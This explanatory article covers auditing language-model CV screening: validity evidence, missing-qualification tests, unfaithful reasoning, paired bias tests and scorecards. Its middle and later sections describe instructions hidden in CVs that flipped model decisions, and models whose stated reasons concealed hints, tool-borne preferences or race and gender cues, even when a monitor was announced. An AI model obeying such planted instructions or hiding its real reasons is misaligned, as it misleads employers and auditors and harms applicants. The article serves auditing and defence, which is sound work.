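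A model trained on recruiters' past choices has a worse problem, because its accuracy measures only how well it imitates the recruiters. If they always turned down people who were changing careers, the model scores well by turning them down too. The employer cannot tell from its records whether this was a mistake, because it hired none of those people.

### Evidence on job performance

The best evidence supports simple scored criteria. In the revised estimates of Sackett and colleagues, the best predictor of job performance was the structured interview, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by a common guide. An employer can see how the scores add up, although each score still depends on a person's judgement. Many psychologists had expected cognitive ability to come first, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*,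 published by SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists. A follow-up by Sackett and colleagues, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, warns against looking only at averages, because how well a method predicts performance varies between studies.

Evidence on machine learning comes mostly from narrower tasks. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) describes six systems that real organisations use to score candidates' written or spoken answers. The models scored the answers as accurately and reliably as human judges, and often improved validity. But the models mostly did a job that a trained person had already defined, so these results do not show that a model can find good workers by picking up its own patterns in CVs. *Classification Performance of Supervised Machine Learning to Predict Human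 Resource Management Outcomes* (Vanhove, Graham and colleagues, 2025) pools results from many models, but how meaningful a pooled figure is depends on the outcomes the models predicted.

The evidence for language models is even thinner. *Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models* (Du, Xin and Wang, 2026) reports strong predictive validity at one software outsourcing company, but it used the models to identify the competencies a job requires from interview transcripts, which is a different task from screening CVs. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside researchers lack a large collection of CVs that has a known correct ranking and was not in the models' training data.

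Nobody can reliably estimate how much accuracy an employer would lose by choosing a readable model. In lending, researchers can measure the gap in AUC between readable and opaque models, and it is often small. An employer that says it needs an opaque model for accuracy should have to show that the model predicts how its own hires later perform better than a scorecard does.

### Do language models notice missing qualifications?

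An auditor without performance data can still check whether a model's assessments reflect the qualifications the employer asked for. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, started with 14 real job descriptions from India, in fields such as software, law and medicine. For each job, they generated a CV with exactly the required qualifications, then made 14 variants by removing up to three of these or adding up to three preferred ones. Experts agreed with the intended order of the CVs in about 80% of judgements. Four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) then assessed each of the 210 CVs 20 times, for a total of 16,800 assessments.

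When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a CV and asked for a score out of 100, every model lowered its average score for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. When they asked only whether to shortlist the candidate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortlisted the weaker CV less often for 12 jobs and GPT-OSS-120B for 11, but MiniMax-M3 did so for only five and Nemotron-3-Ultra for two. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time.

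The models also had to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. MiniMax-M3 recognised 26% of the missing requirements, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised 87%. The order of the CVs also affected the models' choices. When the stronger of two CVs came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time.

These tests show that an employer cannot assume a language model applies the employer's criteria, and that the model's answer can depend on whether the software is set to request a score or a decision. The tests do not measure who would do the job well.

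### Why a fluent reason may not be the cause

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, based on all the text so far. If the software asks for the score first, the model writes the reason after the score, and the reason only has to fit it. If the reason comes first, the score can depend on it. But the score can also depend directly on anything else in the CV, including the name, and the name may have influenced which reasons the model wrote.

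*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out a factor that affected the decision, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. An explanation that attributes a rejection to a lack of skill in SQL, a database language, would be both if SQL had no effect on the model's decision and the candidate's age counted against them.

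In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested whether models state their true reasons by adding hints to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models followed the hints without mentioning them. In 2025 Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 newer open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a simple keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are normally all a rejected applicant would see. The rates also differed by up to 12.9 percentage points depending on which of three methods was used to classify the same responses.

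*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them signs of a user's preferences, such as elitist or egalitarian views, either in the user's message or in emails or notes that arrived through a software tool. When a model's answer followed the preference, its reasoning was less likely to record the decision to follow it if the sign came through a tool or if the model had to infer the preference. This held for all 15 models, and telling them that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably help. A screening system that reads a manager's emails could therefore pick up a preference for graduates of expensive universities and apply it without any record.

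*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that hints are a fair test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to a sound argument that it then actually uses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that, on average, models' explanations help people predict what the models will do, but it also reports a case in which the explanation was seriously misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave their occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced, with the same occupation, the prediction reversed.

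### Four tests of a stated reason

An auditor can test a language model's stated reasons in four main ways. One is to compare the reason with the CV, which shows only whether the two are consistent. In the other three, the auditor changes something and observes the effect, which can show causation.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reason with the CV | Whether the stated fact is true | Whether that fact affected the score |
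| Add or remove the stated qualification | Whether the qualification affects the score | Whether unstated factors affect it too |
| Change one identity cue, such as a name | Whether the cue affects the score | What the model inferred from the cue |
| Edit the model's internal representation of a trait | Whether that representation affects the score | Whether it also carries information about something else |

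### Checking the reason against the CV

Roy and colleagues used the first test to see what happens to a model's reasons when someone tampers with a decision. In some cases, an unauthorized employee told the model to change the outcome. In others, the instruction was hidden in the CV. They compared the model's decisions and reasons with and without the tampering in 2,191 cases where its original decision was not the one the tamperer wanted.

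The tampering reversed 93 decisions, and all 93 had new faults in their justifications. In one example, the model changed a requirement from "unmet" to "met", although the candidate's qualifications were the same. Among the 2,098 decisions that did not change, only eight had new faults.

The 93 out of 93 result is not very surprising, because no accurate justification can support shortlisting a candidate who lacks a required qualification that nobody has the authority to waive. To justify that choice, the model has to misstate the evidence, contradict itself or cite a waiver that does not exist. The finding is still useful to an employer, because inconsistent reasons can be a warning that someone has manipulated the result.

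Consistent reasons are much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. A model could reject someone because of their name but output a different reason that is true of the CV, such as that it does not mention SQL. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not show whether a reason reflects the model's internal calculation.

### Changing one qualification

If the stated reason is "no SQL experience", the auditor can add a line about SQL to the CV and have the model score it again. The auditor should also try an irrelevant line of the same length, in case any edit changes the score.

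*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) shows why that control matters. The "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions, such as films, each with a short profile. Small open-weight models chose one and listed a specific fact as missing from a rival's profile. About 32% of these claims were false, because the profile did contain the fact.

When a model's complaint about a rival was true, Rastogi added the missing fact to the rival's profile and asked the model to choose again. One group of three models chose the rival significantly more often with the missing fact than with an irrelevant sentence. For another three models, the difference was not significant. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect on a rival the model had criticised than on an option it had not mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, an auditor could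 easily mistake the effect of editing a profile for proof that the stated reason was real.

### Changing one identity cue

A paired test of bias uses two versions of the same CV that differ in only one detail, such as whether the name is a man's or a woman's. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 such pairs, and only the woman gets an interview in 60 of them and only the man in 20. If the name had no effect, those 80 pairs would split about evenly, and a split of 60 to 20 would almost never happen. The model therefore favours women, whose interview rate is four percentage points higher.

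The auditor still can't tell which of the 60 men missed out because of his name, since chance alone would probably produce about 20 such cases. To find out for one applicant, the auditor has to run both versions of his CV many times.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran paired tests of language models on real CVs from information technology. Simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate almost eliminated bias, but it returned when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, with Black candidates favoured over white ones and women over men.

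The written reasons did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of three commercial models for keywords and had another model review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, changed its decision when the race or gender cue changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

Asking for reasons can also change the decisions. In one company setting, the racial gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back with the top-10% instruction. An auditor should therefore test the exact prompt the employer uses. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) accounts for this by assessing anonymised CVs both with and without a written rationale.

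In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) later automated the search for unstated factors. They had a language model propose factors that might sway a decision, then tested each one on pairs of applications. They reported a factor if it had a significant effect and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. On 1,336 hiring cases, five of seven models favoured women and five favoured names or affiliations associated with Black people, mostly by three to five percentage points. One model also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it.

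In a lending example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two applications that differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one explanation the debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem, while in the other the applicant's good credit outweighed the same ratio. Both explanations cited a real number from the file, so a consistency check would have passed both.

The method misses some biases. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain traits, the method detected 85% of these biases. It also counts a factor as mentioned even if the model writes that the factor is irrelevant, so it would miss a model that regularly dismissed race as irrelevant and then used it anyway.

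### Auditing each decision for bias

An employer may also want to know which individual decisions to review. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes scoring each case twice, once as it is and once with protected traits set to the values of the favoured groups. The difference between the two scores is the effect of those traits, and the audit flags any decision that changes from one scoring to the other.

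Barach tested this on a logistic regression trained on US census data, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for advancing to the next round. The traits changed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. In about 132 cases, or 0.9% of all decisions, the person would have advanced without those traits. The size of the score difference identified the changed decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging members of disadvantaged groups.

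That AUC does not show how well the audit finds discrimination, because the same two scores define which decisions changed. It also makes harmed applicants seem harder to find than they are. The audit has already identified every rejection that the traits caused, so an employer could find all the harmed applicants by reviewing just those 132 cases. Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest differences finds 55% of the harmed applicants.

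The explanations attached to the flags are less reliable. In Barach's worked example, changing the protected traits raises a woman's score from 28.1 to 66.3, a difference of about 38 points, but the itemised effects of sex, age and race add up to only 21.5. The score difference comes from the model itself, while the itemised figures come from a separate linear formula. The audit could therefore correctly identify a harmed applicant but give her an incomplete explanation.

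This method can show what caused a decision when the model has named inputs. It would be harder to apply to a language model reading a CV, because a person's sex or race may be apparent from their name, university, clubs or career breaks. Even on the census data, correcting every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's to men's success rates only from 0.08 to 0.45. Education and working hours, which the audit treated as merit, still accounted for some of the difference.

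### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether they could remove the bias from inside the model. As a language model reads a CV, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and a trait such as race often corresponds to a direction among them. They worked as follows:

1. Run the model on texts that signal one group or the other, and average its internal numbers for each group.
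2. Take the difference between the two averages as the direction for that trait.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
4. As the model reads each CV, shift its internal numbers along that direction to the midpoint.

In symbols, the shift is

$$v' = v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)\,u,$$

where $v$ is the list of numbers before the change and $v'$ after it, $u$ is the direction, scaled to a length of one, $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along it, and $b$ is the midpoint. If one group averages 4 and the other −2, the midpoint is 1. A CV at 3 and a CV at −5 both move to 1, so the model can no longer tell them apart in that direction.

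In four open-weight models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. It changed the average acceptance rate in previously unbiased settings by at most 1.8%, which suggests that it did not simply disrupt the models. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a percentage point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

The experiment also helped explain an earlier result, in which the models favoured candidates who mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who mentioned Georgetown or Emory. Neutralising the direction for race sharply reduced this gap. Karvonen and Marks had found that direction in a separate set of texts that did not concern these colleges, so the reduction is good evidence that the models were responding to race rather than to something else, such as prestige. However, the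 direction might also carry related information, such as social class.

The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor could not make it on a commercial model available only through queries. It can show that race affected a set of scores, but not whether a missing SQL qualification was the real reason for one rejection.

### Letting a scorecard decide

An employer can avoid much of this by using the language model only to fill in a form from the CV, then making the decision with a readable scorecard. For a software job, the scorecard might award 20 points each for experience with SQL, web interfaces and automated testing, plus 10 points per year of experience up to 40, with a pass mark of 80. A candidate with three years' experience and everything except SQL gets 70 points. SQL would have raised the total to 90, so "no SQL experience found" is the exact reason for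 the rejection. This would make it much easier to comply with a law that requires accurate principal reasons.

How the model fills in the form remains opaque. At the rate Roy and colleagues measured, MiniMax-M3 would overlook most missing requirements, and an applicant could lose out if a model overlooked a qualification they did have. But these errors are far easier to correct than errors in an unexplained score. The software can quote the line that supports each entry, and an applicant who sees "no SQL found" can point to the line the model missed without knowing why it missed it.

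An auditor should still run paired tests on the form. A model might record "led a project" as leadership experience under a man's name but not under a woman's, and the scorecard would then accurately add up biased entries. Instructions hidden in CVs are also a risk. One attack in *Can AI Judge You?* was an instruction to mark every requirement as met, and Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following hidden instructions even after the researchers labelled the text as untrusted. The form should also record only facts, because an entry such as "communication skills, 1 to 10" would bring back the opaque judgement that the scorecard was meant to replace.

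The employer should also be careful about letting a language model write the rejection letter. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied systems in which fixed rules made the decision and a language model explained it. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either was enough to disqualify them. The model's explanation was true but mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced their assets and reapplied, they would have been refused again.

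Arunkumar V tested 20 models on refusals that mostly had several independent reasons. The best commercial models cited enough reasons for the applicant to reverse the decision in up to 99% of cases, and the weakest open-weight model did so in only 23%. Checking whether the cited reasons were true barely helped identify the bad explanations. Asking the models to list every rule that applied helped, but Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the decision rules. This is easy with a scorecard, because a short program can list every missing requirement and its points.

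A scorecard may still reject someone with an unusual background whom a good recruiter, or a language model given the whole CV, would have picked out. An employer could measure this loss by running both the scorecard and the language model, hiring a random selection of the applicants on whom they disagree, and comparing how those people perform. This would also give the employer some evidence about people it normally never hires.
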